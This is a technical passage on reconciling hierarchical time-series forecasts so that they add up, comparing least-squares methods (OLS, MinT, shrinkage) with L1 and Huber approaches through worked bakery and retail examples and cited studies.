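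Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman (2020), in *Hierarchical Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity Demand with Smart Meter Data*, build the joint distribution from past data. They forecast half-hourly consumption for 1,578 British households and 55 totals, up to the whole East Midlands. Single households have irregular, skewed consumption with occasional spikes, while the totals are much smoother. The method runs in four steps:

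1. Forecast a separate distribution for every series in the hierarchy.
2. Revise the mean forecasts so that they add up, using information from all levels.
3. Draw samples from the distributions, and reorder them so that their ranks move together as they did in past data.
4. Add up the reordered samples to get the distribution of each total.

Suppose the samples are 2, 5 and 9 for one household and 1, 4 and 6 for another. If on three past days the first household ranked lowest, middle and highest while the second ranked middle, lowest and highest, the pairs are (2, 4), (5, 1) and (9, 6). The totals are 6, 6 and 15, with a median of 6. Sorting both lists and pairing them in order would instead give totals of 3, 9 and 15, with a median of 9, which equals the sum of the household medians, 5 + 4. Hu and Kang point out that pairing sorted samples imposes comonotonicity. The medians then add up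 because of the sorting, so their agreement is not evidence about the data.

Ben Taieb and colleagues apply the reordering to small groups of series, working up the hierarchy, because estimating how all 1,578 households vary together would need far more data. They found that the dependencies within these groups were enough to make the forecasts coherent.

Other methods start from distributions for all series and change them jointly, either by moving each simulated draw to a nearby coherent one or by conditioning on the series adding up. With either method, forecasters should reconcile the distribution before taking medians or solving problem (c). Hu and Kang show that reconciling the quantiles themselves generally gives different numbers from taking quantiles of the reconciled distribution. The two approaches give the same median for normal distributions but may not for skewed ones.

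Checking a joint distribution is harder than checking a point forecast. Kolassa recommends putting more effort into joint distributions, but notes that methods for scoring them are still at an early stage. The logarithmic score, a standard choice for single series, can give an incoherent distribution a better score than the correct coherent one. Kolassa mentions the energy score and the variogram score as alternatives. A forecaster can at least compare the total's simulated distribution with past totals, because a wrong dependence assumption makes its intervals too narrow or too wide.

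### Publishing medians that do not add up

If different people use the forecasts for different decisions, they may not need numbers that add up. Kolassa describes a retailer whose shops reorder by product and day, whose regional warehouses reorder by product and week, and whose promotion planners work by brand and week for the whole chain. A planner who loses as much from one unit too many as from one too few should get the median of the series being planned. Forcing the planners' medians to add up would make at least one of the forecasts worse.

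Forecasters have reported several numbers from one distribution before. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018), a study of supermarket sales, used the best point forecast for each error measure. Hu and Kang did something similar with their tourism forecasts, reporting a mean and a 0.8 quantile for each region. The means had the lower average squared error, 1.31 against 1.49. The quantiles had the lower cost when a missing unit cost four times as much as a leftover one, 1.67 against 2.61, and they were better in all 28 quarters.

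Incoherent medians cause trouble when one person's decision limits another's. Ben Taieb and colleagues give the example of a power grid, where each level can distribute only the electricity that the level above has supplied. The amounts sent must add up, apart from losses on the way, so separate medians would not make a workable plan. Here the forecaster needs to solve problem (c), with weights or unequal penalties that reflect how much harm errors at each level do.

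Readers who see that the branch medians sum to less than the median for the total may think there is a mistake. Publishing the means beside the medians, with a note that only the means are meant to be added, prevents most of this confusion. Many organisations have only incoherent point forecasts, without joint draws or full distributions, so their remaining option is to adjust those forecasts directly.

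## Making forecasts add up by least squares

Suppose a bakery with two branches forecasts tomorrow's sales as 100 loaves in total, 50 at North and 30 at South. It has a record of past errors but no probabilities. The total is 20 loaves more than the sum of the branches. The bakery could close this gap by lowering the total, raising the branch forecasts, or doing some of each. L2 reconciliation makes the forecasts add up while minimising the sum of the squared changes, usually after dividing each one by a measure of how unreliable that forecast has been.

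### Splitting a gap of 20 loaves

With equal weights, each forecast changes by a third of the gap. The squared changes then sum to 133, compared with 400 if only the total changes. Forecasters call this ordinary least squares (OLS) reconciliation.

Equal shares are hard to defend if South's forecasts are usually within a loaf of the outcome and the total's forecasts often miss by four. Suppose the standard deviations of the errors are 4 for the total, 3 for North and 1 for South, so the variances are 16, 9 and 1. If the total falls by $d_T$ and the branches rise by $d_N$ and $d_S$, the problem is

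$$\min \; \frac{d_T^2}{16} + \frac{d_N^2}{9} + \frac{d_S^2}{1} \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_T + d_N + d_S = 20.$$

At the minimum, shifting a little of the change from one series to another does not reduce the loss, so the ratio of change to variance must be the same for all three. The series therefore take 16/26, 9/26 and 1/26 of the gap.

| Forecasts | Total | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
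| Base forecasts | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| OLS | 93.33 | 56.67 | 36.67 |
| Error standard deviations 4, 3 and 1 | 87.69 | 56.92 | 30.77 |
| Error standard deviations 2, 3 and 1 | 94.29 | 62.86 | 31.43 |

Least squares adjusts every forecast in proportion to its error variance. Halving the total's standard deviation from 4 to 2 raises North's forecast by almost six loaves, although nothing about North has changed. A poor estimate of one variance therefore affects all the forecasts.

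Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, interpret reconciliation as combining forecasts, which is easier to explain to a branch manager. North has two forecasts, its own 50 and an indirect one of 70, which is the total minus South. If the errors are uncorrelated, the direct forecast has a variance of 9 and the indirect one 16 + 1 = 17. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives 50 × 17/26 + 70 × 9/26 = 56.92, the reconciled forecast. Li and colleagues prove that in any hierarchy, MinT combines each bottom series' own forecast with one indirect forecast for every aggregated series, using the weights that minimize the error variance. OLS gives the bakery's direct forecasts a weight of 2/3 and the indirect ones 1/3, however reliable they are.

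### The formula for any hierarchy

With many series and levels, the problem is

$$\min_{\tilde{\mathbf{y}}} \; (\hat{\mathbf{y}}-\tilde{\mathbf{y}})' W^{-1} (\hat{\mathbf{y}}-\tilde{\mathbf{y}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{\mathbf{y}} = S\mathbf{b} \text{ for some } \mathbf{b}.$$

This is a weighted regression in which the base forecasts are the outcomes, the columns of $S$ are the inputs and the bottom forecasts $\mathbf{b}$ are the coefficients. Its solution is

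$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = S\,(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}\,\hat{\mathbf{y}}.$$

For the bakery, the OLS formula solves $2b_N + b_S = 150$ and $b_N + 2b_S = 130$, giving $b_N = 56.67$ and $b_S = 36.67$.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2022), in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, show an equivalent form that makes the sharing of the gap visible:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \hat{\mathbf{y}} - W U (U' W U)^{-1} U' \hat{\mathbf{y}}.$$

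Each column of $U$ holds one adding-up rule. For the bakery, $U$ is the single column (1, −1, −1), so $U'\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the gap of 20. The product $WU$ determines how the gap is split among the series. With uncorrelated errors, $WU$ is (16, −9, −1).

Correlated errors can change the direction in which reconciliation moves a forecast. Suppose the errors of the total and of North have a covariance of 10 (a correlation of 0.83). Then $WU$ is (6, 1, −1), and the reconciled forecasts are 80 for the total, 46.67 for North and 33.33 for South. North's forecast goes down, even though the branch forecasts added up to less than the total's. North's forecast has usually been too high when the total's was, and the gap suggests that the total's is too high today.

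The three base forecasts are a point in three-dimensional space, and all the coherent sets of forecasts form a plane in it. Reconciliation projects the point onto the plane. OLS projects it perpendicularly, to the nearest point on the plane, while other choices of $W$ project it at a slant. Forecasts that already add up lie on the plane, so reconciliation doesn't change them.

The method is older than hierarchical forecasting. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, trace it to Richard Stone's 1942 work with David Champernowne and James Meade on the precision of national accounts. Nobody ever learns the true values of national accounts, but forecasters see the outcomes, so they can estimate each forecast's reliability from its past errors.

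### What each choice of W assumes

| Choice of $W$ | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The identity matrix (OLS) | Errors are uncorrelated and equally large in every series | Series differ greatly in size |
| The number of bottom series in each series (structural scaling) | Errors of the bottom series are uncorrelated and equally variable | Some bottom series are much harder to forecast than others |
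| The variances of past errors (variance scaling) | Errors of different series are uncorrelated | The same events disturb many series |
| The full covariance matrix of past errors (MinT) | The past shows how errors vary together | The history is short relative to the number of series |
| The same matrix with its covariances shrunk towards zero (MinT with shrinkage) | Large estimated covariances are partly chance | Some strong correlations are real |

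OLS needs no history, which makes it useful for new products. But it changes small and large series by the same amounts. If the base forecasts were 100 for the total, 112 for North and 3 for South, OLS would forecast sales of −2 loaves at South.

Structural scaling needs no history either. It gives the total of two branches a variance of 2 and each branch a variance of 1, so the total moves by half of the 20-loaf gap. The reconciled forecasts are 90 for the total and 55 and 35 for the branches.

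Variance scaling counts some noise that should cancel out. If North unexpectedly sells five more loaves, the total also rises by five, so the outcomes still add up and the surprise doesn't help identify which forecast caused the gap. Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, proves that this shared noise has no effect on the MinT solution. For example, suppose unpredictable daily variation at each branch adds 4 to its error variance, and hence 8 to the total's. The full matrix then has variances of 24, 13 and 5, with a covariance of 4 between the total and each branch, and MinT still gives 87.69 for the total, 56.92 for North and 30.77 for South. Using only the variances gives 88.57, 56.19 and 32.38, which changes South's forecast by about three times as much as the full matrix does.

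The full covariance matrix solves this problem but is hard to estimate. A hierarchy of 112 series has 6,328 different variances and covariances, and ten years of monthly data give only 120 errors per series. When there are more series than past periods, the estimated matrix has no inverse. *The optimal reconciliation approach*, a textbook section, recommends shrinkage in that case, which leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every covariance by a number between 0 and 1. If the bakery halves the covariance of 10, North's forecast rises from 50 to 55 instead of falling to 46.67.

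Wickramasuriya simulated a hierarchy of 43 series with non-negative error correlations, using 100 past periods. Relative to the base forecasts, OLS reduced the overall mean squared error by 4.3%, variance scaling by 14.0%, the full matrix by 15.1% and the shrunken matrix by 17.3%. With 300 periods, the reduction from the full matrix grew to 19.5%. In the middle level of the hierarchy, however, all four methods made the forecasts slightly worse with 100 periods.

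Most forecasters estimate $W$ from one-period-ahead forecast errors and use it for every horizon. They assume that all of $W$ grows by the same factor as the horizon lengthens, so the factor cancels out of the formula. This assumption fails if, for instance, the total's forecasts lose accuracy faster than the branches' do.

### What least squares guarantees

Tomorrow's sales will add up, so the outcome lies somewhere on the plane of coherent values. Under OLS, the base forecasts, the reconciled forecasts and the outcome form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras's theorem,

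$$\|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{y}-\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\|^2 + \|\tilde{\mathbf{y}}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2.$$

OLS therefore never increases the sum of squared errors over all series. For the bakery, it reduces this sum by exactly 133.3 whatever the actual sales are. The guarantee holds without assumptions about bias, covariances or the shape of the distribution, but individual forecasts can get worse. If sales turn out to be 100 in total, 60 at North and 40 at South, the sum of squared errors falls from 200 to 66.7, but the total's forecast goes from exactly right to 6.67 too low.

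Other choices of $W$ have the same guarantee only if the squared errors are weighted by $W^{-1}$. With the variances of 16, 9 and 1, reconciliation lowers the weighted sum of squared errors for these sales from 111.1 to 95.7 but raises the ordinary sum from 200 to 246.

MinT's guarantee holds on average. Among all linear methods that keep unbiased forecasts unbiased, MinT gives reconciled forecasts with the smallest total error variance. This total is the trace of a covariance matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, and Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) named the method after it in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*. The next table gives the error variances for the bakery if the errors are uncorrelated, average zero and have standard deviations of 4, 3 and 1.

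| Method | Total | North | South | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 16 | 9 | 1 | 26 |
| Bottom-up | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| OLS | 8.22 | 5.89 | 3.22 | 17.33 |
| Structural scaling | 6.50 | 6.13 | 2.13 | 14.75 |
| MinT | 6.15 | 5.88 | 0.96 | 13.00 |

OLS lowers the sum of the error variances by a third but more than triples the variance at South, whose forecasts were the most reliable. MinT improves the forecasts for every series, and Wickramasuriya proves that, on average, MinT is at least as good as both OLS and the base forecasts for each series.

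That proof needs unbiased base forecasts and the true $W$. Given both, the solution does not depend on how heavily the evaluator weights each series. Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Forecast reconciliation: A geometric view with new insights on bias correction* that MinT minimises the expected loss for a class of weighted squared errors. By contrast, the coherent forecasts with the lowest expected absolute error changed whenever the weights did.

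The constraints also have to be linear. If one series is the ratio of two others, as an unemployment rate is, the coherent forecasts form a curved surface. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) shows that projecting onto such a surface can make the forecasts worse, and that the risk depends on the surface's curvature and its distance from the base forecasts.

### Why the theory is about means

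The conditions for MinT all concern averages. An unbiased forecast has an average error of zero, and the average of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the averages. So if the forecasts for the total and for South are unbiased, their difference is an unbiased forecast for North. True means always add up, so if forecasts of the mean don't, at least one of them is wrong.

Median forecasts for skewed series can all be exactly right and still leave a gap between the forecast for the total and the sum of the forecasts for its parts. Least-squares reconciliation would treat that gap as forecast error.

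The theory also fails when the base forecasts are biased, but bias is often easy to correct. If the bakery's forecasts for the total have been 10 loaves too high on average, it should subtract 10 before reconciling. This reduces the gap from 20 to 10 and changes the reconciled forecasts from 87.69, 56.92 and 30.77 to 83.85, 53.46 and 30.38. For Australian tourism, Panagiotelis and colleagues found that correcting bias and then reconciling was more accurate than doing either alone.

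### Does the gain come from the constraint?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that part of the gain from reconciliation, which forecasters usually credit to the adding-up constraint, comes from combining information. In most studies, a separate model forecasts each series from its own past, so every base forecast contains information that the others lack, and reconciliation combines these forecasts.

This conflicts with MinT's assumption that nothing in the past of any series could improve any of the base forecasts. A forecast for North that ignores South's history meets this condition only if that history would not improve it, which is unlikely for two branches in the same town.

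Nguyen and colleagues tested the argument on two simulated series that share a hidden driver, and on their total. They used the correct model for each series' own history, so estimation error did not affect the results. They also tried their own method, which regresses each series' past outcomes on the past base forecasts of all series. The regression forecasts add up automatically because the outcomes do and every regression has the same inputs. The figures are sums of mean squared errors over 10,000 forecasts.

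| Method | Each forecast uses its own series' past | One forecaster also knows the driver's next value |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| OLS | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| MinT | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| Regression on all base forecasts | 8.484 | 3.952 |

The constraint is the same in both columns, but MinT reduces the error by 0.4% in one and 44% in the other. The large gain comes from one forecaster's knowledge, which reaches the other series through the gap. MinT uses only the gap, so it leaves forecasts that already add up unchanged. The regression can improve even those, because it can also use the forecasts themselves.

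The regression has many more coefficients to estimate. Wickramasuriya proved that such a method beats MinT on average if the forecaster knows the right coefficients. With estimated coefficients, it increased the error by 9.2% in the simulation of 43 series with 100 periods. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a penalty that shrinks the coefficients.

They compared the methods on monthly tourism in Australia, in 112 series from the country down to 77 regions. These are the changes in mean squared error relative to ARIMA base forecasts, a standard type of time-series model, averaged over horizons of one to twelve months:

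| Method | Australia | Regions | All series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +59.1% | 0% | +34.2% |
| OLS | +0.7% | −4.8% | −2.4% |
| Variance scaling | +28.2% | −4.0% | +13.7% |
| MinT with shrinkage | +16.1% | −5.7% | +6.0% |
| Regression without a penalty | +300% | +411% | +341% |
| Regression with a penalty (best version) | −6.3% | −14.1% | −9.9% |

OLS reduced the error over all series, as Pythagoras's theorem requires. MinT improved the regional forecasts but made the national forecast worse, and the national series is so large that it dominates the overall average. Six versions of the penalised regression with an intercept had overall gains ranging from 1.1% to 9.9%, so the best one overstates what a forecaster choosing in advance could expect. The results are still a strong reason not to assume that MinT's guarantee holds in practice. A forecaster should compare the reconciled forecasts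 with the base forecasts on held-out data at each level before replacing them.

### Repairs for bad estimates and bad forecasts

Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, allow for error in the estimate of $W$. They draw 5,000 random samples of past periods, estimate $W^{-1}$ from each, and use the spread of the estimates to set a lower and an upper bound for every entry. They then find the linear rule from base forecasts to bottom forecasts that minimises weighted squared error on past data under the worst matrix within those bounds. This is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

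They compared this method with MinT on four data sets. The table gives the RMSE relative to the base forecasts, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Data and test period | Top level: MinT | Top level: worst-case method | Bottom level: MinT | Bottom level: worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart sales, 21 weeks | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Australian births, 5 years | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
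| Australian tourism, 3 years | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Swiss electricity, 19 days | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The worst-case method was better than MinT at the top level every time, but much worse for the tourism zones. Aikawa and colleagues suggest that the estimate of $W$ was already good for the tourism data, so guarding against errors in it made the forecasts too cautious. They note that the bounds that worked best on the tourism validation data were narrower, but this is only indirect evidence.

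Unlike MinT's, their rule also doesn't have to keep unbiased forecasts unbiased, so some of its advantage may come from learning which forecasts to trust, as in the regression of Nguyen and colleagues, rather than from allowing for errors in $W$. Solving the problem took tens of seconds for hierarchies of at most 35 series, and the authors consider it impractical for very large ones.

Another fix is to leave out the worst base forecasts. Under least squares, a bad forecast for one series changes all the others. Assigning that series a larger variance reduces the damage, and in the limit the whole adjustment falls on that series and its base forecast has no influence. If the bakery doesn't trust its total, this gives the bottom-up forecasts of 80, 50 and 30. If it doesn't trust North, the forecasts are 100, 70 and 30. The bakery can't drop two of the three, because the remaining one would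 not determine the others.

In a large hierarchy, it is hard to decide which series to drop. *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection* (Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya, 2025) uses optimisation to select the series, based on either in-sample or out-of-sample information, and adjusts the weights of the remaining series at the same time. In two simulation studies and on Australian labour-force and tourism data, this improved accuracy most at higher levels of aggregation, at longer horizons and when some base models were badly specified. It also made the results less sensitive to the estimate of $W$, which is useful when a forecaster has no good way to choose one.

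Estimating $W$ from very short series remains difficult. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (2024) tested an iterative version of MinT on such series. The method reduced RMSE more than its competitors did in many of the simulated scenarios.

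## Making forecasts add up by least absolute deviations

Least squares spreads a gap over every series, so one bad base forecast disturbs all the others. L1 reconciliation charges for the size of each change instead of its square. It usually closes a gap by changing a few forecasts and leaving the rest alone. This is problem (b):

$$\min_{\tilde{\mathbf{y}}} \; \sum_i w_i\,|\hat{y}_i-\tilde{y}_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{\mathbf{y}} = S\mathbf{b} \text{ for some } \mathbf{b}.$$

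The formula contains base forecasts and reconciled forecasts but no outcomes. In *Essays on Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting*, Franca Lila (2023) starts from the errors of the reconciled forecasts, which a forecaster would like to minimise. Those errors are not yet known at reconciliation, so Lila instead minimises the distance between the reconciled and base forecasts.

### Why the result is not a set of medians

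Minimizing expected absolute error for an uncertain outcome gives its median. L1 reconciliation instead minimizes the absolute distance to the base forecasts, which are fixed numbers, so the result depends on what those forecasts are. If they are means that already add up, L1 reconciliation returns the same means, however skewed the distributions.

Starting from medians does not guarantee that the reconciled forecasts are medians either. Two independent Gamma(2,1) series each have a median of 1.678, but their total has a median of 3.672, which is 0.316 more than the sum of the two medians. With equal weights, L1 reconciliation may lower the total to 3.356, its 43rd percentile, or raise one series to 1.994, its 59th percentile. Either way, one of the three forecasts is no longer a median. Finding the coherent forecasts with the least expected absolute error is problem (c), which requires the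 joint distribution.

Wang and colleagues also pose a problem that involves the outcomes, which is to find the fixed linear rule from base forecasts to reconciled ones that minimises the expected loss on the reconciled forecast errors. They present this as a reformulation of their method. The two problems have the same solution, MinT, for squared error, but their solutions generally differ for absolute error. Suppose the errors of the bakery's forecasts are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 4 for the total, 3 for North and 1 for South. The expected absolute error of a normal forecast error is 0.80 times its standard deviation, and MinT gives every series the smallest possible standard deviation, so MinT solves the problem that involves the outcomes. Its expected absolute errors sum to 4.70 loaves. L1 reconciliation with weights of one over the standard deviation always gives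 the bottom-up forecasts here, and their expected absolute errors sum to 5.71 loaves, 22% more.

Scoring forecasts by MAE therefore does not justify L1 reconciliation. If the base forecast errors are independent and follow Laplace distributions, L1 reconciliation finds the coherent values with the highest likelihood. In practice, the reason to use it is that most base forecasts are nearly right and a few are badly wrong.

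### One series takes the whole gap

The bakery's base forecasts are 100 loaves in total, 50 at North and 30 at South, so the total is 20 more than the sum of its parts. Lowering the total by $d_T$ and raising North by $d_N$ and South by $d_S$ closes the gap if the three changes add up to 20, and the loss is $w_T d_T + w_N d_N + w_S d_S$. Each loaf of change adds the weight of its series to the loss, however the other loaves are divided, so the loss is smallest when all 20 go to the series with the smallest weight.

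For absolute errors, the natural weight for each series is the inverse of its typical error size, so the table uses one over the standard deviation.

| Standard deviations (total, North, South) | Weights | L1 forecasts (total, North, South) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | 0.25, 0.33, 1 | 80, 50, 30 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.5, 0.33, 1 | 100, 70, 30 |
| All equal | 1, 1, 1 | Any split of the 20 loaves |

Least squares divided the same gap among all three series and gave 87.69, 56.92 and 30.77 in the case of the first row.

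Between the first two rows, the total's standard deviation falls from 4 to 2 and its forecast rises from 80 to 100. The forecast jumps at a standard deviation of 3, where the total and North have equal weights, so it is 80 at 3.1 and 100 at 2.9. If the bakery estimates the standard deviation from 24 past errors, the estimate is typically off by about 14%, so re-estimating the weights every month could move the total's forecast by 20 loaves even when nothing about tomorrow has changed.

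Ellis (1998) describes this instability in least-absolute-deviations regression, where arbitrarily small changes to some data sets can substantially change the fit. In reconciliation, the weights cause the jumps. If the weights stay fixed and never produce tied solutions, small changes in the base forecasts lead to small changes in the reconciled ones. A forecaster can therefore avoid most jumps by rarely re-estimating the weights, and can check for remaining risk by raising and lowering each weight by a tenth and solving again.

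### How many forecasts can stay the same

A larger hierarchy has several gaps, and the solution is less obvious. The forecaster can get the L1 forecasts by using the same regression as least-squares reconciliation but fitting it by least absolute deviations. The data points in this regression are the base forecasts, and the coefficients are the reconciled bottom forecasts. Some best fit passes through at least as many points as there are coefficients, so it leaves at least as many base forecasts unchanged as there are bottom series.

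The sliding argument for regression lines also applies here. As long as a solution matches fewer base forecasts than there are bottom series, we can move it without increasing the loss until it matches another.

The number of forecasts that must change is therefore at most the number of aggregated series, which is one out of three in the bakery example. Franca Lila reconciles forecasts of Brazil's electricity consumption for the national total, four classes of consumer and 20 combinations of class and region. Five of these 25 series are aggregates, so at least 20 base forecasts can stay as they are. Least squares would normally change all 25.

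### Finding a wrong forecast among seven

Consider four products in two groups. The correct forecasts are 10, 20, 30 and 40 for the products, 30 and 70 for the groups, and 100 for the total. They add up. Now suppose a clerk types 60 instead of 30 for the first group. With equal weights, the two methods give these forecasts:

| Series | Base forecast | L1 | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 10 | 10 | 17.14 |
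| Product 2 | 20 | 20 | 27.14 |
| Product 3 | 30 | 30 | 27.14 |
| Product 4 | 40 | 40 | 37.14 |
| Group 1 | 60 | 30 | 44.29 |
| Group 2 | 70 | 70 | 64.29 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 108.57 |

L1 reconciliation restores the correct 30. Lowering the group's forecast to 30 makes the sum of absolute changes 30. Keeping the forecast higher by some amount reduces its own change by that amount, but products 1 and 2 must then change by at least as much combined, and either the total or group 2 must change as well. Every other solution therefore has a larger sum.

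OLS corrects about half of the mistake and spreads some of it to every other series. If the outcomes equal the correct forecasts, OLS reduces the sum of squared errors from 900 to 429, as guaranteed, but raises the sum of absolute errors from 30 to 48.6. The errors in the OLS forecasts also grow with the mistake. If the clerk had typed 600, OLS would forecast 145.71 for product 1, while the L1 forecasts would not change.

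Real base forecasts also contain small errors. Suppose they are 11, 19, 31 and 40 for the products, 60 and 73 for the groups, and 100 for the total. L1 reconciliation keeps the four product forecasts and changes the groups to 30 and 71 and the total to 101. Its absolute errors against the correct values sum to 5, compared with 44.9 for OLS. L1 removes the large error but does not average out the small ones, so the errors in the product forecasts carry through to the total of 101.

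### Which of two siblings is wrong?

A mistake in a bottom-level forecast is harder to locate. Suppose the group forecasts and the total are correct, but the clerk types 40 instead of 10 for product 1. The first two products now add up to 60, while their group's forecast is 30. L1 reconciliation with equal weights makes the pair add up to 30 and leaves the other series unchanged, so it changes only the pair that contains the mistake. But lowering product 1 by 30, lowering product 2 by 30, and splitting the 30 between them all give the same total absolute adjustment. The forecasts 10 and 20, 25 and 5, and 40 and −10 are therefore all optimal.

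The seven numbers alone cannot determine how to split the sum between the two products, because the other series depend only on that sum. Weights can determine the split if past errors show that one product's forecasts are usually worse. Ruling out negative forecasts narrows the range, but product 1 can still take any value from 10 to 30.

This tie is common with equal weights, because whenever L1 reconciliation changes a bottom forecast, it could make the same change to an unchanged sibling instead, with the same loss. The bottom forecasts then depend partly on the software, so two analysts who both report "L1 reconciliation with equal weights" can get different results from the same data.

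L1 reconciliation can also fail when two totals have matching errors. Suppose the product forecasts are correct, but the forecasts for the first group and the overall total are 60 and 130, each 30 too high, perhaps because the same false signal affected both models. Correcting the two totals requires a total absolute adjustment of 60. Raising product 1 or product 2 by 30 requires only 30, so L1 reconciliation keeps both wrong forecasts and changes a correct one.

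In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candes and Tao recover a list of numbers from corrupted linear measurements by minimising the sum of absolute errors. They prove that the recovery is exact if few enough measurements are corrupted and the measurement matrix satisfies certain conditions. *Highly robust error correction by convex programming* extends the approach to data in which every measurement contains a small error and some also contain large ones, and compares the result with the ideal solution for data without the large errors.

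A summing matrix is poorly suited to this purpose. Moving a unit from one sibling to the other changes only two measurements, so one wrong measurement is enough to create a tie. A forecaster has to use the matrix that the hierarchy gives, whereas a code designer can choose one that spreads each number over many measurements. One result in *Highly robust error correction* uses matrices with columns chosen at random.

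Sharon, Wright and Ma give an algorithm that finds how many arbitrarily wrong measurements an L1 estimator can withstand with a given matrix. For the seven series with equal weights, this number is zero if any forecast can be wrong, as the sibling example shows. If only the group and total forecasts can be wrong, L1 reconciliation withstands any single wrong forecast, but not every pair.

### When the weights turn L1 into bottom-up

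For each bottom series, least-squares reconciliation takes a weighted mean of the series' own forecast and the indirect forecasts from the totals above it. L1 reconciliation takes the weighted median of these forecasts, with the other bottom forecasts held fixed.

When the clerk types 60 for group 1, product 1 has its own forecast of 10, an indirect forecast of 60 − 20 = 40 from the group, and another of 100 − 90 = 10 from the total. The median of the three is 10. But if a series' own forecast has more than half of the weight, the weighted median equals that forecast, whatever the indirect forecasts are. If this holds for every bottom series, L1 reconciliation changes no bottom forecast and gives the same result as the bottom-up approach.

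The condition is that each bottom weight exceeds the summed weights of the totals above it:

$$w_j > \sum_{i \text{ above } j} w_i \quad \text{for every bottom series } j.$$

Revising one series at a time can miss better solutions that change several together, so the proof has to cover joint changes. Start from the bottom-up forecasts and change each bottom forecast $j$ by $d_j$. This adds $\sum_j w_j|d_j|$ to the cost. Each total moves by at most the sum of the $|d_j|$ below it, so it can come closer to its base forecast by no more than that. Adding up over all totals, the saving is at most

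$$\sum_j |d_j| \sum_{i \text{ above } j} w_i,$$

which is smaller than the added cost if the condition holds. No change pays for itself, and the bottom-up forecasts are the only solution.

Popular weights often meet this condition. Under structural scaling, the standard deviation of a total grows with the square root of the number of series in it, so the L1 weight is one over that root. Wang and colleagues simulate nine bottom series in groups of three. Each bottom series has a weight of 1, each group $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.577$ and the total $1/\sqrt{9} = 0.333$. The two weights above each bottom series sum to 0.910, less than 1, so L1 reconciliation is the same as bottom-up. Accordingly, in their simulations where a third of the series have occasional large errors, the two methods' changes in RMSE differ by at most 0.001 percentage points.

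The same calculation applies when every total has $k$ parts. The weights above a bottom series are then $k^{-1/2}$, $k^{-1}$, $k^{-3/2}$ and so on, and their sum stays below $1/(\sqrt{k}-1)$, which is at most 1 when $k \ge 4$. So with structural weights and four or more parts under every total, L1 reconciliation is always bottom-up, however many levels the hierarchy has. The sum first exceeds 1 at three levels of totals when $k=3$ and at two levels when $k=2$.

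In these cases L1 reconciliation does not protect against a bad bottom forecast, even if the forecaster chose it for its robustness to outliers. If the clerk types 400 instead of 40 for one of the nine series, L1 reconciliation with structural weights keeps the 400 and raises both the group total and the overall total by 360.

Larger weights on the totals restore protection against errors in the bottom forecasts but reduce protection against errors in the totals. Suppose the totals above a bottom series have a combined weight greater than that of the series. If all those totals are too high by the same amount, the bottom-up solution no longer minimizes the loss, and L1 reconciliation changes at least one correct bottom forecast. Forecasts that are more likely to be badly wrong should therefore get smaller weights. A retailer with thousands of unchecked product forecasts and a total that an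 analyst reviews every week has good reason to give the total a large weight. If the product forecasts are reliable and the total comes from a crude model, bottom-up may be the right choice.

Before using L1 reconciliation, a forecaster should add up the weights of the series above each bottom series. This takes one line of code and shows whether the method can give a different result from simply summing the bottom-level forecasts.

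### Huber's loss in reconciliation

Huber's loss works like least squares for small gaps and more like L1 for large ones. When Wang and colleagues use variance scaling, they divide each change by the standard deviation of its series' errors. They base the threshold on the usual factor of 1.345.

For the bakery with standard deviations of 4, 3 and 1, and a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations, the forecasts are 83.36 for the total, 53.03 for North and 30.34 for South. These lie between the MinT and L1 forecasts. For gaps up to 8.74 loaves, the method matches MinT. For larger gaps, it closes the rest of the gap by adjusting only the total, so North never changes by more than 3.03 loaves or South by more than 0.34.

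Huber's loss makes the jumps smaller, but removes them only when the gaps are small enough to stay in its quadratic part. If the total's standard deviation falls below 3, as in the L1 example, the total's forecast still jumps, by 11.5 loaves instead of 20.

In the seven-series example with 60 entered for group 1, a threshold of 2 and equal weights, the group's forecast becomes 31.82 and the total's 101.09. Those figures would be the same if the clerk had typed 600, so the mistake shifts the forecasts by only a small, fixed amount.

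The threshold matters a great deal, and it is unclear how to set it. Franca Lila estimates the scale from the changes that reconciliation makes, and one of the two methods divides the median absolute change by 0.6745. In the seven-series example, this scale is small because the six correct forecasts change little. If the program recalculates the scale after every round and multiplies it by 1.345 to get the threshold, the threshold falls towards zero by about 9% a round, and the forecasts approach the L1 solution.

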